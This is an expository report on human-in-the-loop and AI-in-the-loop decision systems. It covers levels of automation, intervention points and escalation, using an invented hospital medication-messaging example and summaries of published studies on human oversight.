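# Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems: who decides, where a reviewer can step in, and when a case is escalated

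## What is a decision loop, and where can people and AI systems sit in it?

Hospitals, banks and software firms use machine learning systems to make or prepare decisions, often with a person involved in the process. In a human-in-the-loop (HITL) design, the AI drives the decision, and a person corrects it, approves it or takes over at set points. In an AI-in-the-loop (AI2L) design, a person makes the decision, and the AI supplies information, options or warnings. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues drew this distinction in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024).

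The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller measures the state of a system, compares it with a target, acts to narrow the gap, and measures again. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate the cycle with a technician who minds an industrial oven. The technician reads the thermometer, keeps a target temperature and a tolerance in mind, and turns dials or opens vents when the temperature drifts. An automatic controller does the same job with a sensor, a setpoint and a heater. Schrills and Franke offer this shared description of human and automatic control to organise design questions, and they state that it is not yet a validated theory of how users behave.

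People and machines can contribute different information to the same loop. In an example from emergency care that Schrills and Franke give, an algorithm uses health data to predict what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. If the prediction leaves this out, the loop starts with incomplete information about the case, which affects every later step.

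### The loop in an invented hospital

Suppose a hospital runs a system that drafts 1,000 messages a day telling patients how to take their medicines at home. Fifty of the messages contain significant errors, and 300 state a dose. The hospital's reviewers, who are pharmacists, have time to read 240 messages a day. These numbers, and those derived from them below, are invented for illustration.

Each message passes through five steps:

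1. Observe: the system reads the prescription and parts of the patient's record.
2. Infer: a model turns this material into a draft. A model is a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers, which training sets so that a given kind of input produces a useful output.
3. Decide: a rule settles whether the draft goes out or waits for a pharmacist.
4. Act: the message reaches the patient's phone.
5. Receive feedback: a patient rings to ask about the message, a pharmacist corrects a draft, or a ward records a bad reaction.

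The last step is much weaker here than it is for the oven. A thermometer shows the effect of every adjustment, usually soon. But if a patient takes the wrong dose for a week and recovers anyway, the hospital's records may not show the error, so the system can repeat it for months. This is a good reason to put a person between deciding and acting, where an error can be corrected before it affects the patient.

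To choose which drafts a pharmacist reads, the hospital needs some quantity to sort them by. One option is confidence, a number attached to each draft that is supposed to indicate how likely the draft is to be right. The hospital can then set a threshold, a cut-off such as 0.9, and hold back every draft that scores below it. Passing a held draft to a pharmacist is an escalation, and so is the pharmacist's passing it on to a specialist with more knowledge or authority. The reviewer is whoever judges the draft, in this case a person, although a hospital could also use a second model as an AI reviewer.

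The pharmacists don't have time to review every message, so it matters which ones they read. If they picked 240 at random, they would see about 12 of the 50 wrong ones. The other 38 or so would reach patients even if the pharmacists caught every error in the messages they read. The simplest rule a cautious manager might write is that a pharmacist reads every message with a dose in it, but that would be 60 more messages a day than they have time to read.

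Now suppose that an automatic check flags 40 of the 50 wrong drafts and 200 of the 950 sound ones, which exactly fills the day's 240 places. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a check flags or blocks, here 200 out of 950, or 21%. Five of every six drafts that the pharmacists review are therefore sound. If they stop or correct 30 of the 40 wrong drafts, their catch rate is 75%. The catch rate covers only the faulty outputs that reach a reviewer, so it can be high even though 20 wrong messages still go out, ten that the pharmacists missed and ten that the check never flagged.

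Besides taking time to read, false alarms can lead people to turn off a system that raises too many of them, as Hobbs and Li (2023) note in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. They cite a study of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, in which a pilot indicated that a single mistake by the automation would probably be enough for it to be turned off.

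### Training loops and operating loops

Much of the machine learning literature instead uses "human-in-the-loop" to refer to people who help build the model. They label examples, supply rules from their field, or mark which of two outputs they prefer. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) describes the aim as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost. In active learning, a common technique of this kind, an algorithm selects the unlabelled examples the model is least certain about for a person to label first.

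In the hospital, a training loop might have pharmacists mark last month's drafts as right or wrong so that the next version of the model makes fewer mistakes. No patient is waiting for those marks. In the operating loop, a pharmacist looks at one of today's messages, which a particular patient may or may not receive. The questions of who decides, where a reviewer can step in and when a case is escalated are all about the operating loop.

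Choosing examples to label is easily confused with choosing drafts to review, because both can send people the cases where the model's output is least certain. The most useful examples to label are those that will improve the model most, whereas review is most useful where a reader is likeliest to prevent harm. For instance, labelling a draft about a drug that the hospital prescribes twice a year could do little to improve the model, but having a pharmacist spend ten minutes reviewing it could still be very worthwhile.

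*Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023), a catalogue for software engineers, separates human involvement in training from human involvement in deployment. Four of its ten patterns concern training, four concern deployment, and two describe forms of cooperation that apply to both. In practice, the two overlap. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes accept and reject buttons whose clicks are later used to refine the system. A pharmacist who corrects a draft in such a system protects the current patient and also produces a training example.

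The same study draws on two engineers' diaries of building a customer-support chatbot and on interviews with eight AI experts. It describes how the human part of the loop changed the chatbot's design. The first prototype composed answers from the company's manuals, but these often differed from how support staff solved problems. The team rebuilt the system around human-written procedures and gave the staff an interface for updating topics and logging questions the chatbot could not resolve. Suksakul and colleagues also argue that the usual engineering frameworks for running machine learning systems give people roles such as reviewer or approver without systematically stating who may override an output, or on what evidence.

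### In, on and out of the loop

Hobbs and Li describe three positions a person can take relative to a system that acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action. This suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them, and their example is planning a trajectory. A pharmacist who must release a message before the hospital sends it is also in the loop.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors its status and gives guidance. Hobbs and Li recommend this where human decisions may be too slow, or where nobody needs to approve each action. In the hospital, a senior pharmacist might watch a screen that shows how many messages have gone out for each drug, and pause the system if messages about insulin suddenly triple. Because she watches the counts, she would probably never read an individual message that harms someone.

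A human out of the loop may give the system some initial instructions but takes no part after that. Hobbs and Li think this can be justified when regular communication with an operator is impossible, as it could be for a spacecraft landing on another planet.

The hospital cannot meet their strict definition of "in the loop" with 240 reviews for 1,000 messages. It still qualifies as HITL in the wider sense, which requires approval or correction only at set points. But a pharmacist is in the loop for only 240 messages a day, and for the other 760 a person can at most be on the loop. If the hospital tells patients that "a pharmacist is in the loop", they still can't tell whether a pharmacist reviewed the message they received.

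The on-the-loop position has a known weakness. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The senior pharmacist at her screen may see nothing unusual for weeks, but the hospital relies on her when something unusual does happen.

Software can also watch over a person. In F-16 fighter aircraft, the pilot flies while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors the aircraft's position relative to the ground. If a crash is close, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since the US Air Force began fitting it in 2014. It uses no machine learning. Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". To avoid interrupting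 competent flying, they set it to act only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. The hospital could use a similar arrangement, in which pharmacists write the messages and software holds any with a dose above the maximum.

### Levels of automation

In, on and out of the loop are coarse categories, and engineers had a finer scale long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching depths where the work became too dangerous, and murky water and signal delays made it hard to steer an arm from the surface. Fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical answer was a computer that could handle short stretches of a task by itself while a person monitored it and sometimes took over.

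Their scale has ten levels. In the version later writers usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts first. It then always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

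Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If a pharmacist leaves her desk for an hour, every draft in her queue waits for her at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

A single number can't show that a system automates some parts of a task heavily and others hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and gave each function its own level of automation. They meant the model to guide the choice of which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In the invented hospital, the level of automation differs between these functions.

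| Function | What happens in the hospital | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The system fetches the prescription and parts of the record | High |
| Analysing it | The model interprets the material and drafts a message | High |
| Deciding | A pharmacist releases 240 messages; a rule releases 760 | Medium for 240, high for 760 |
| Acting | The system sends whatever has a release | High |

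Even for the 240 messages that a pharmacist approves, she enters at the third function and depends on the two before it. If the system failed to fetch a recent kidney test, the draft may read well and still recommend too much of the drug. She can catch the error only if she opens the record herself, which takes time that the hospital has probably not given her.

The 1978 scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for programming work and maps them onto it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces current scales for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, back to the 1978 scale through the levels of driving automation. One of these current scales, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant,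 approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the approver can set conditions for this contact in advance. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

The wording of these roles affects which cases a person reviews. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve on its own. Under that narrower description, no pharmacist would see a message with the wrong dose, because the error would not stop the system from sending it. A hospital using the 2025 version could require approval for every stated dose, but it would then have to find time for the other 60.

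## What separates a human-in-the-loop system from an AI-in-the-loop system?

In both designs a person and a model pass information back and forth, so their diagrams can look much alike. Natarajan and colleagues argue that researchers have called many systems "human-in-the-loop" even though a person is in charge and the AI only helps. They explain the difference with two examples.

One example is a service that recommends videos. A person can correct it when it shows something inappropriate, or deliberately feed it bad material. Either way, the system takes the feedback into account and chooses which video to show. In the other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a man with diabetes for pain from a knee injury. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that the pain is acute and that relieving it matters more. If he never told her about the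 diabetes, she changes the prescription.

Both systems compute a response from what a person tells them, but the recommender picks the video itself, while the physician writes the prescription. If her hospital switched off the AI, she would still treat patients, though perhaps less efficiently. Without its AI, the video service would have no recommendations to correct.

The paper appeared in December 2024 and at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025, and is a position paper with no experiments. It gives reasons for treating the two designs differently, but no evidence that teams who do so build better systems.

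### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan and colleagues name three differences: control, the source of bias, and evaluation. Each affects what a team has to build.

On control, they describe a HITL system as a mostly autonomous agent that may ask people for specific help, so its builders must decide when it asks and how it uses the answer. An AI2L system is added to a decision process that people already run. It might give the physician a summary drawn from several sources, a set of allowable actions and the likely consequences of each. Much of the work goes into what the system shows her, because it can affect the patient only through her.

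Their account of bias is less clear. In one passage they trace bias in HITL systems mainly to the data and to the people who advise the system, some of whom may be hostile, so the system has to estimate how credible each adviser is. For AI2L systems they blame mainly the model and its data, and they ask for explanations the user can follow and estimates of how credible each data source is. In their closing discussion, however, they say the AI2L system has the additional human source of bias, because people can misread its output. A team can account for both passages by checking for human bias wherever human judgement enters. In the invented hospital, a pharmacist who keeps changing doses to match an outdated guideline could pass that habit on to a HITL system that learns from her corrections. In an AI2L version, she might follow only the warnings she already agrees with.

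The distinction matters most in practice when evaluating a system. Teams usually score HITL systems by accuracy, precision (the share of the system's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). These metrics also matter for AI2L systems, but they don't measure whether the system helps. A warning about steroids and diabetes could be right every time and change nothing if physicians already think of it, while a cruder warning about something they often forget might do more good. Researchers can test for this with an ablation study, in which they remove a component and measure what changes. Natarajan and colleagues therefore call such studies useful for HITL systems and essential for AI2L systems. In the physician's case, researchers would compare her decisions and her patients' health with and without the warnings.

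They also list questions to answer before deploying an AI2L system. Does a task people already perform need AI at all? Would AI make the work faster, better or both? What hazards would it add, and how could anyone measure the improvement objectively?

### Which tasks to automate and which to share

Natarajan and colleagues sort twelve tasks from six fields into those to automate, where a person corrects the AI, and those for a person and an AI to share, where the person decides.

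| Field | Automate (HITL) | Share (AI2L) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Formulating a treatment plan |
| Driving | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs | Managing inventory |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known defects | Designing quality assurance |
| Finance | Detecting fraud | Advising on investments |
| Education | Grading assignments | Updating the curriculum |

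The tasks to automate are narrow and have fairly clear right answers. The tasks to share are broader, and many of them contain narrow ones, which is why Natarajan and colleagues describe the designs as nested. They argue that checking whether two drugs interact is well understood and suits HITL, but that it is one step within general medical diagnosis, which is less clearly defined and suits AI2L. The more narrowly someone looks at a field, the more likely they are to find HITL problems rather than AI2L ones.

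A label such as "human-in-the-loop" means little unless it is clear which process it describes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a car that requires the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver has a different role in each of these processes, even during a single journey.

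The table doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. It lists early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a task to automate, yet telling a healthy person that he has the disease could harm him greatly. How well defined a task is gives some indication of how often a machine will get it right, but a hospital would also want to know the consequences of its errors.

### Three tests of who decides

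The argument suggests three questions about a real system: which of the two, human or AI, can act without the other's approval, whether the process would exist without the AI, and whose performance the organisation measures.

Consent is the most direct of these. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, ask whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or must first be told to act. Baum and Laux define this distinction causally. They call a person a gate if no output can take effect without her contribution, and a switch if the system produces outputs by default but she can prevent, change or override them. On the ten-level scale of automation, the person changes from a gate to a switch between level 5, where she must approve an action, and level 6, where she can only veto it. Baum and Laux point out that the scale shows this as one more step in degree, although it is a change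 in kind.

A person can decide some actions within a system while the AI decides others. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid under the rule that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. A person must therefore approve every rejection. But the system still ranks the applicants, and someone it ranks near the bottom of a long queue could wait a long time for help without being rejected.

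It also matters whether the person can act without the machine. The physician can prescribe with or without the AI's advice. A pharmacist in the invented hospital is a gate for the 240 drafts she reviews, but she only responds to drafts the system has written and selected. A system can therefore have a human gate without being AI2L.

Asking whether the process would exist without the AI easily separates the physician from the video service. The test works less well when an organisation has changed how it works to fit the system. Pharmacists could once have written every message themselves, but a hospital that now sends 1,000 a day and has time to review 240 would have to hire more staff or send fewer messages to return to that.

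How an organisation evaluates a system is weaker evidence of its type, because the organisation may measure the wrong thing. If the hospital reports only the share of correct drafts, it is treating the model as the decision-maker, whereas reporting whether patients take their medicines properly assesses the whole process, including the pharmacists. An AI2L system is still AI2L if its owners evaluate only the model's accuracy, but they don't know whether the whole system works.

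### Hard cases

Natarajan and colleagues put fraud detection among the tasks to automate, even though a person confirms each flag before the bank acts on it. Suppose a bank handles a million payments and its model flags 1,000 of them. An investigator decides what happens to the 1,000, but the other 999,000 go through on the model's judgement alone, including any fraud it missed. The investigator's authority over flagged payments resembles AI2L, but HITL better describes the whole process because the model determines which payments she sees.

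A system is harder to classify when the clinician using it accepts nearly every suggestion. She can ignore the AI and would still see patients without it, so the system is AI2L by consent and by existence. It is less clear whether she is really making the decisions, and her acceptance rate can't settle that. If she accepts 97 of 100 suggestions, and three of the 100 are wrong, she may have caught every error by rejecting those three, or missed every error by rejecting three correct ones.

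To find out more, the hospital could have her record her own decision before the suggestion appears, or withhold suggestions in a random sample of cases. The order matters because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this bias, called anchoring, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Baum and Laux likewise distinguish a person who forms her judgement independently from one who forms it through the system, even if both have the same power to approve or refuse.

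An assistant can also change category over time. Cheng and Cheng (2026) observe in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that many systems start as AI2L, with a person in full control and the AI analysing or recommending. Once the assistant can carry out actions itself, authority begins to shift to it. People then step in only when risk, uncertainty, ambiguity or a policy calls for them, rather than taking part throughout. For example, a tool that suggests wording to a pharmacist becomes a HITL system if the hospital lets it send routine messages and ask her about the rest, though its interface might barely change.

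Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the organisation can safely automate them. But the approvals of the clinician with the 97% acceptance rate are evidence that the suggestions are good only if she would have noticed bad ones. If she has stopped checking, a hospital that relied on her approvals would remove a safeguard that had already failed, without learning how often the AI is wrong. The hospital would also need to know what share of bad suggestions she catches, or have the suggestions she approved checked independently.

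### When formal authority and actual influence come apart

Many people who use AI agents are in the clinician's position. In another position paper, Mitchell and colleagues describe users who want an agent to finish a task but have to approve its steps. After many requests, they can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The material they would need to check, including the agent's plans, choice of tools and reasoning, arrives faster than they can read it. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers coped by trusting the agent to follow its plan and by assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers still had the authority to refuse, but they based their decisions on signals that came largely from the agent.

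*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, makes the stronger claim that human oversight and the promised gain in productivity are incompatible when a general-purpose model writes the whole analysis. The paper accepts that people can oversee a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score. An officer is expected only to decide whether the score makes sense given what else she knows, not to check how the tool computed it. But a model that writes the whole analysis does the work that would have given her that wider knowledge. She could regain it by redoing the analysis, but then the tool would save little time.

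That seems right for some tasks but too strong for others. Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it. For example, a pharmacist can compare a dose in a message with the prescription in seconds. But an officer judging whether a summary of 500 witness statements leaves out something important may have to read most of them. A reviewer's influence therefore depends partly on how much of the error is visible in the output itself.

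It also depends on time. Suppose pharmacists spend two minutes on each of the hospital's 240 daily reviews, or eight hours in total. If the hospital announced that pharmacists now decide on all 1,000 messages and the AI only assists, the same staff would have about 29 seconds for each message. They would have formal authority over 760 more messages a day, but only about a quarter of the time to review each one.

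### How the output depends on the person's answer

The program a person works with also limits her influence. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe this limit using oracle machines. In the theory of computation, an oracle machine is an abstract computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In their version the oracle is a person, and the system's design determines when the machine queries her and what it does with her reply.

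They call a question a real query if the computation can branch at that point and more than one output is still possible afterwards. If the program ignores the answer, or reaches the same output whatever the person replies, it is not a real query. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, which ends the computation without an output and does not count as a separate output.

This gives three classes. Here *x* is the case, *g* is the machine's computation, and *h* is the person's answer to whatever the machine shows her.

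| Class | Real queries | Output | In a route planner | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | *g*(*x*), or nothing if she stops it | The driver takes the one route on offer or ignores it | A pharmacist can only release or block a draft |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | *h*(*g*(*x*)) | The driver picks from several routes | A pharmacist picks one of three drafts, or rewrites the draft |
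| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed beforehand | Depends on *x* and a series of answers, each of which can change the next question | The driver says she wants to visit her sister, answers questions about timing and luggage, and may end up on a train | The system asks about kidney function, then about other drugs, and drafts the message from the answers |

In the theory of computation, trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which gives an output for every input without help. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns its problem into a single query and returns the answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may make repeated queries and compute between them.

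Chiodo and colleagues' classes describe how far a person can shape an output, not how much harm she can prevent. They acknowledge that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role. In the running example, pharmacists stop or correct 30 of the 40 wrong drafts they see each day. If they did this only by blocking drafts, the set-up would be classed as "trivial" monitoring, but it would still protect 30 patients a day.

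The theory also doesn't account for human limits. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. A person can answer twenty questions in a few minutes but could never read the list, as Chiodo and colleagues themselves note.

They recommend involved interaction where possible because it gives people more chances to notice problems and bring in what they know. However, it also adds branches to the computation, which makes it harder to work out afterwards whose contribution led to a bad result. They support this with theoretical argument and accounts of past failures, but report no experiment comparing the classes.

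In one of these accounts, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel could take over at any time but could not otherwise change what the system did, so Chiodo and colleagues class the set-up as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before, and warned the employee, who was looking down, 0.2 seconds before. A person takes about that long to react, so anyone who relied on the warning would have been too late to take over.

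A system can appear to belong to a different class from the one it is in. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit agency's score as a solely automated decision where lenders rely heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues read this set-up as trivial monitoring that looked like endpoint action, because the person at the lender considered only the score. Their formal definition does not quite give that result, since the person's answer could still change the outcome. The person is dispensable because a simple cut-off would have given the same answers. So even a real query can add nothing if the person has no information or judgement beyond what the machine already has.

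This makes the classes hard to verify, because showing that a person's answer matters is much harder than showing that the system asks for it. An auditor could start by giving the system different answers for the same case and checking whether the output changes. This test would detect a program that discards the answers, but not a reviewer who always gives the same one.

### A city-planning system built as AI-in-the-loop

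*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system whose builders deliberately chose an AI-in-the-loop (AI2L) design. UK planning authorities must publish the documents that come with planning applications and protect the personal information in them, so officers spend much of their time finding and removing names, addresses and signatures.

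The system reads each document and fills in fields such as its title and date, which the officer corrects and saves. It lists every piece of personal information it finds, with a confidence score, and removes each item only after the officer confirms it. It can also mark features such as a north arrow on a site plan if she asks. A permanent log records what the system suggested and what she chose. The builders use officers' corrections to improve the system and send the cases it is uncertain about for extra review. They decided it should not learn to approve its own suggestions, which rules out the route to automation that Cheng and Cheng propose.

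All published results come from a controlled proof of concept with 440 documents, not from the pilot that began at four authorities in autumn 2025. The median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of suggestions. The system found 97% of names, 94% of addresses and 92% of signatures.

For items on the list, this is clearly AI2L because the officer decides, and officers did the same work before the system existed. But the list omitted 8% of signatures. Unless the officer also reads the document for what the system missed, those signatures will go onto the public register without anyone having decided to publish them. Asking for consent to every removal does not close this gap, which also exists in fraud detection.

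The evaluation also falls short of what Natarajan and colleagues ask of an AI2L system. Malmqvist and Barber sensibly emphasize recall, because a missed item is the main danger. Their other results cover speed, acceptance and ease of use, but they do not report how much personal information remained after officers used the system, compared with officers working alone. Without that comparison, the 30 seconds saved could reflect less searching or less careful checking.

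### Conflicting uses of the terms

Authors use the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "AI-in-the-loop" in incompatible ways, so anyone comparing studies has to look at what each system does. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Schöning and Westerkamp, 2023) uses its title phrase for almost the opposite of AI2L. In its concept, the AI does most of the task and prompts the user for help when it is uncertain or detects a dangerous situation, which Natarajan and colleagues would call HITL. FutureAGI, a software vendor, uses the phrase in its glossary entry *What Is AI in the Loop?* for an AI reviewer, a model that grades or screens outputs in place of a person.

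Sources also disagree about what "human-in-the-loop" means. *CHARLIE* (2026) presents a system that extracts and organises evidence for forensic analysts, who review everything before using it. It calls the system both decision support and human-in-the-loop, which is the mislabelling that Natarajan and colleagues criticise. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) defines human-in-the-loop as a person keeping the main authority to decide, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise reserves the final decision for people. Baum and Laux apply the term wherever a decision needs a person's approval to take effect. By their definition, the prescribing physician is in the loop, while someone who can only correct the video recommender is on the loop.

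Other papers use different names for the AI2L arrangement. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) reports the term "algorithm-in-the-loop" along with three principles from Green and colleagues. The principles are that people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, correctly judge its performance and their own, and use it without bias regarding race, gender and other sensitive attributes. *Metis AI* (2026) prefers the term "human-in-the-lead".

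Wilson and colleagues find the distinction that Natarajan and colleagues draw useful, but they would rather drop the term "loop". They object that, unlike a controller's instruction, a decision about a person does not normally return to the source of the information. In their view, vague talk of a human in the loop also allows "humanwashing", in which a reassuring phrase hides how little that human can do. They ask authors to state who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

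Those details matter more than the label, but the labels are still useful if their meanings stay fixed. The rest of this report follows Natarajan and colleagues in using HITL for systems where the AI drives the decision and AI2L for systems where a person makes it. A model that judges another model's output is an AI reviewer in either design. The hospital's message system is HITL, even for the 240 drafts that wait for a pharmacist, because the system writes them and selects which ones she sees.

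## What is an intervention point, and what can be measured at it?

An intervention point is a defined place in a system's operation where a reviewer can inspect, change, approve or stop what the system does. The description "a pharmacist checks the messages" identifies the reviewer but leaves out seven other parts of the intervention point, any of which can affect whether the pharmacist catches an error.

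| Part | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Place in the process | After the model drafts a message and before the hospital sends it |
| Indicator | A risk score from an automatic check |
| Threshold | The score above which a draft waits, which the hospital sets so that about 240 a day do |
| Reviewer | A pharmacist |
| Information shown | The draft, the prescription and the patient's latest kidney test |
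| Permitted actions | Release, edit or block the draft, or pass it to a specialist |
| Time limit | Two hours, after which the draft moves to another pharmacist |
| Record kept | The original draft, any change, the pharmacist's reason and the time she took |

If the kidney test result were missing from the screen, the pharmacist could still change the dose but would have no reason to. If unanswered drafts went out after two hours instead of moving to a colleague, she would become a switch rather than a gate for those drafts.

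Software companies sometimes use the term more narrowly. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform uses "intervention points" for the places where a classification model scans for harmful material. An AI agent has four: the user's input, the agent's proposed call to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final output. The customer chooses which risks to scan for at each point and what happens when the scan finds one. If the customer gives an agent its own set of these controls, that set completely replaces the underlying model's set, so any risk it leaves out goes unchecked, even if the model's set covered it.

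### Where a reviewer can step in

The earliest intervention point is before the system runs, when someone decides what it may do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about software security, calls these limits an "action envelope". A responsible person sets out which actions the system may take by itself and within what bounds, and anything else waits for approval or is unavailable. For example, the hospital's chief pharmacist could exclude all chemotherapy drugs from automated messages. This works however fast the system runs, but it prevents only the kinds of error she thought of beforehand.

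A reviewer at the input can notice, before the model writes anything, that the record lacks a recent kidney test, but she can't catch mistakes the model later makes with complete information.

A plan is worth reviewing when a system works in several steps. Suppose an agent proposes to message every patient who takes a recalled drug, using a list of last year's prescriptions. A pharmacist who reads the plan can see that it would miss patients who started the drug this year, which would be hard to spot by reading any one message. But approving the plan doesn't prevent a badly worded message later, or stop the agent from departing from the plan.

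Approval before each action gives closer control but takes more of the reviewer's time, and the situation can change while the agent waits. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, points out that even a short delay between checking and acting can make an action wrong. It also notes that one command can bundle many small operations, so a reviewer may approve a single line with far-reaching effects. Many organisations keep runs short. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention.

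Just before release, the reviewer can see exactly what the patient would see. This is the last chance to prevent harm altogether, but omissions can be hard to notice in a finished text. A message that lacks a necessary warning about alcohol reads as smoothly as one that doesn't need the warning.

After release, a reviewer can only limit the damage and prevent a repeat. If the hospital finds a wrong dose at noon, a pharmacist can ring the patient before the evening tablet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists as a separate problem restoring a system to an earlier state without undoing its outside consequences. For example, deleting a message from the hospital's records does nothing about tablets the patient has already taken.

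Errors often become visible at a different point from where they began. Chen and colleagues build their framework around this difference, though they offer it as a way to organise the literature and not as a tested causal model. In the hospital, a pharmacist reviewing drafts might correct the same kidney-related error every day for a month because a setting stops the system from reading new laboratory results. A reviewer checking the system's input could protect all patients, not only those whose drafts the pharmacist sees.

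### An architecture for medication instructions

In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (intelligent user interfaces), Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) describe a system that does almost the same job as the invented hospital's. It turns clinical text into medication instructions for patients, including those with cognitive disabilities or low vision, to read after a consultation.

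The process begins with profiles of these readers, rules for adapting text to them, and the accessibility standards that the text must meet. A language model then writes the instructions within fixed templates. Next come four checks:

- Readability: two formulas for Spanish text, which work from the length of words and sentences.
- Semantic fidelity: BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close the draft is in meaning to the source.
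- Factual consistency: AlignScore, which estimates whether the source supports what the draft claims.
- Ease of understanding: ratings from 1 to 5 that people give, with comments.

An escalation policy holds a draft for mandatory review when a score crosses its threshold, uncertainty is high, or the draft contains a safety-critical passage. Typical triggers are a dose that contradicts the structured medication record and a missing warning about a known contraindication. Reviewers can approve, reject or edit the draft, or ask for a revision, and the system logs their reasons under the relevant requirement. In the last stage, the team uses these logs to change the rules, prompts and thresholds. Supervisors on the loop also watch for trends, such as reviewers repeatedly overriding the same kind of output.

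Jerry and colleagues treat the automatic scores as "risk detectors" that trigger a review, and leave the verdict to people. This makes sense because "take one tablet twice a day" and "take two tablets once a day" are equally easy to read and share most of their words, so the first two checks could easily pass either one. For some drugs, confusing the two instructions would be dangerous.

However, nobody reviews a draft that passes every check, so the scores alone decide what happens to it. The fourth check can't help choose which unread drafts to hold, because a rating exists only once someone has read the text. It is more useful for improving the rules later. The policy could also trigger more reviews than people can do, as it would if the invented hospital treated every stated dose as safety-critical.

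The paper reports no user study. Jerry and colleagues have implemented the architecture but have yet to test how well the automatic scores agree with human judgement, which they list as future work. Until someone does that, it is unclear how many bad instructions the system would hold back, or how many of those the reviewers would notice.

### From noticing a problem to acting on it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a cycle in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. In the paper's example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices that the tool has misread a scan, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override it, and changes the report. The same cycle can run more slowly at a higher level. A safety officer who sees a pattern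 of such errors can raise it, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected patients.

The cycle helps show why a reviewer missed something. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she also needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Suppose a pharmacist releases a draft with too high a dose. The kidney test may not have been on her screen, or she may have overlooked it or misjudged what it meant for this drug. Training would help if she misjudged the test, but not if it was missing from her screen.

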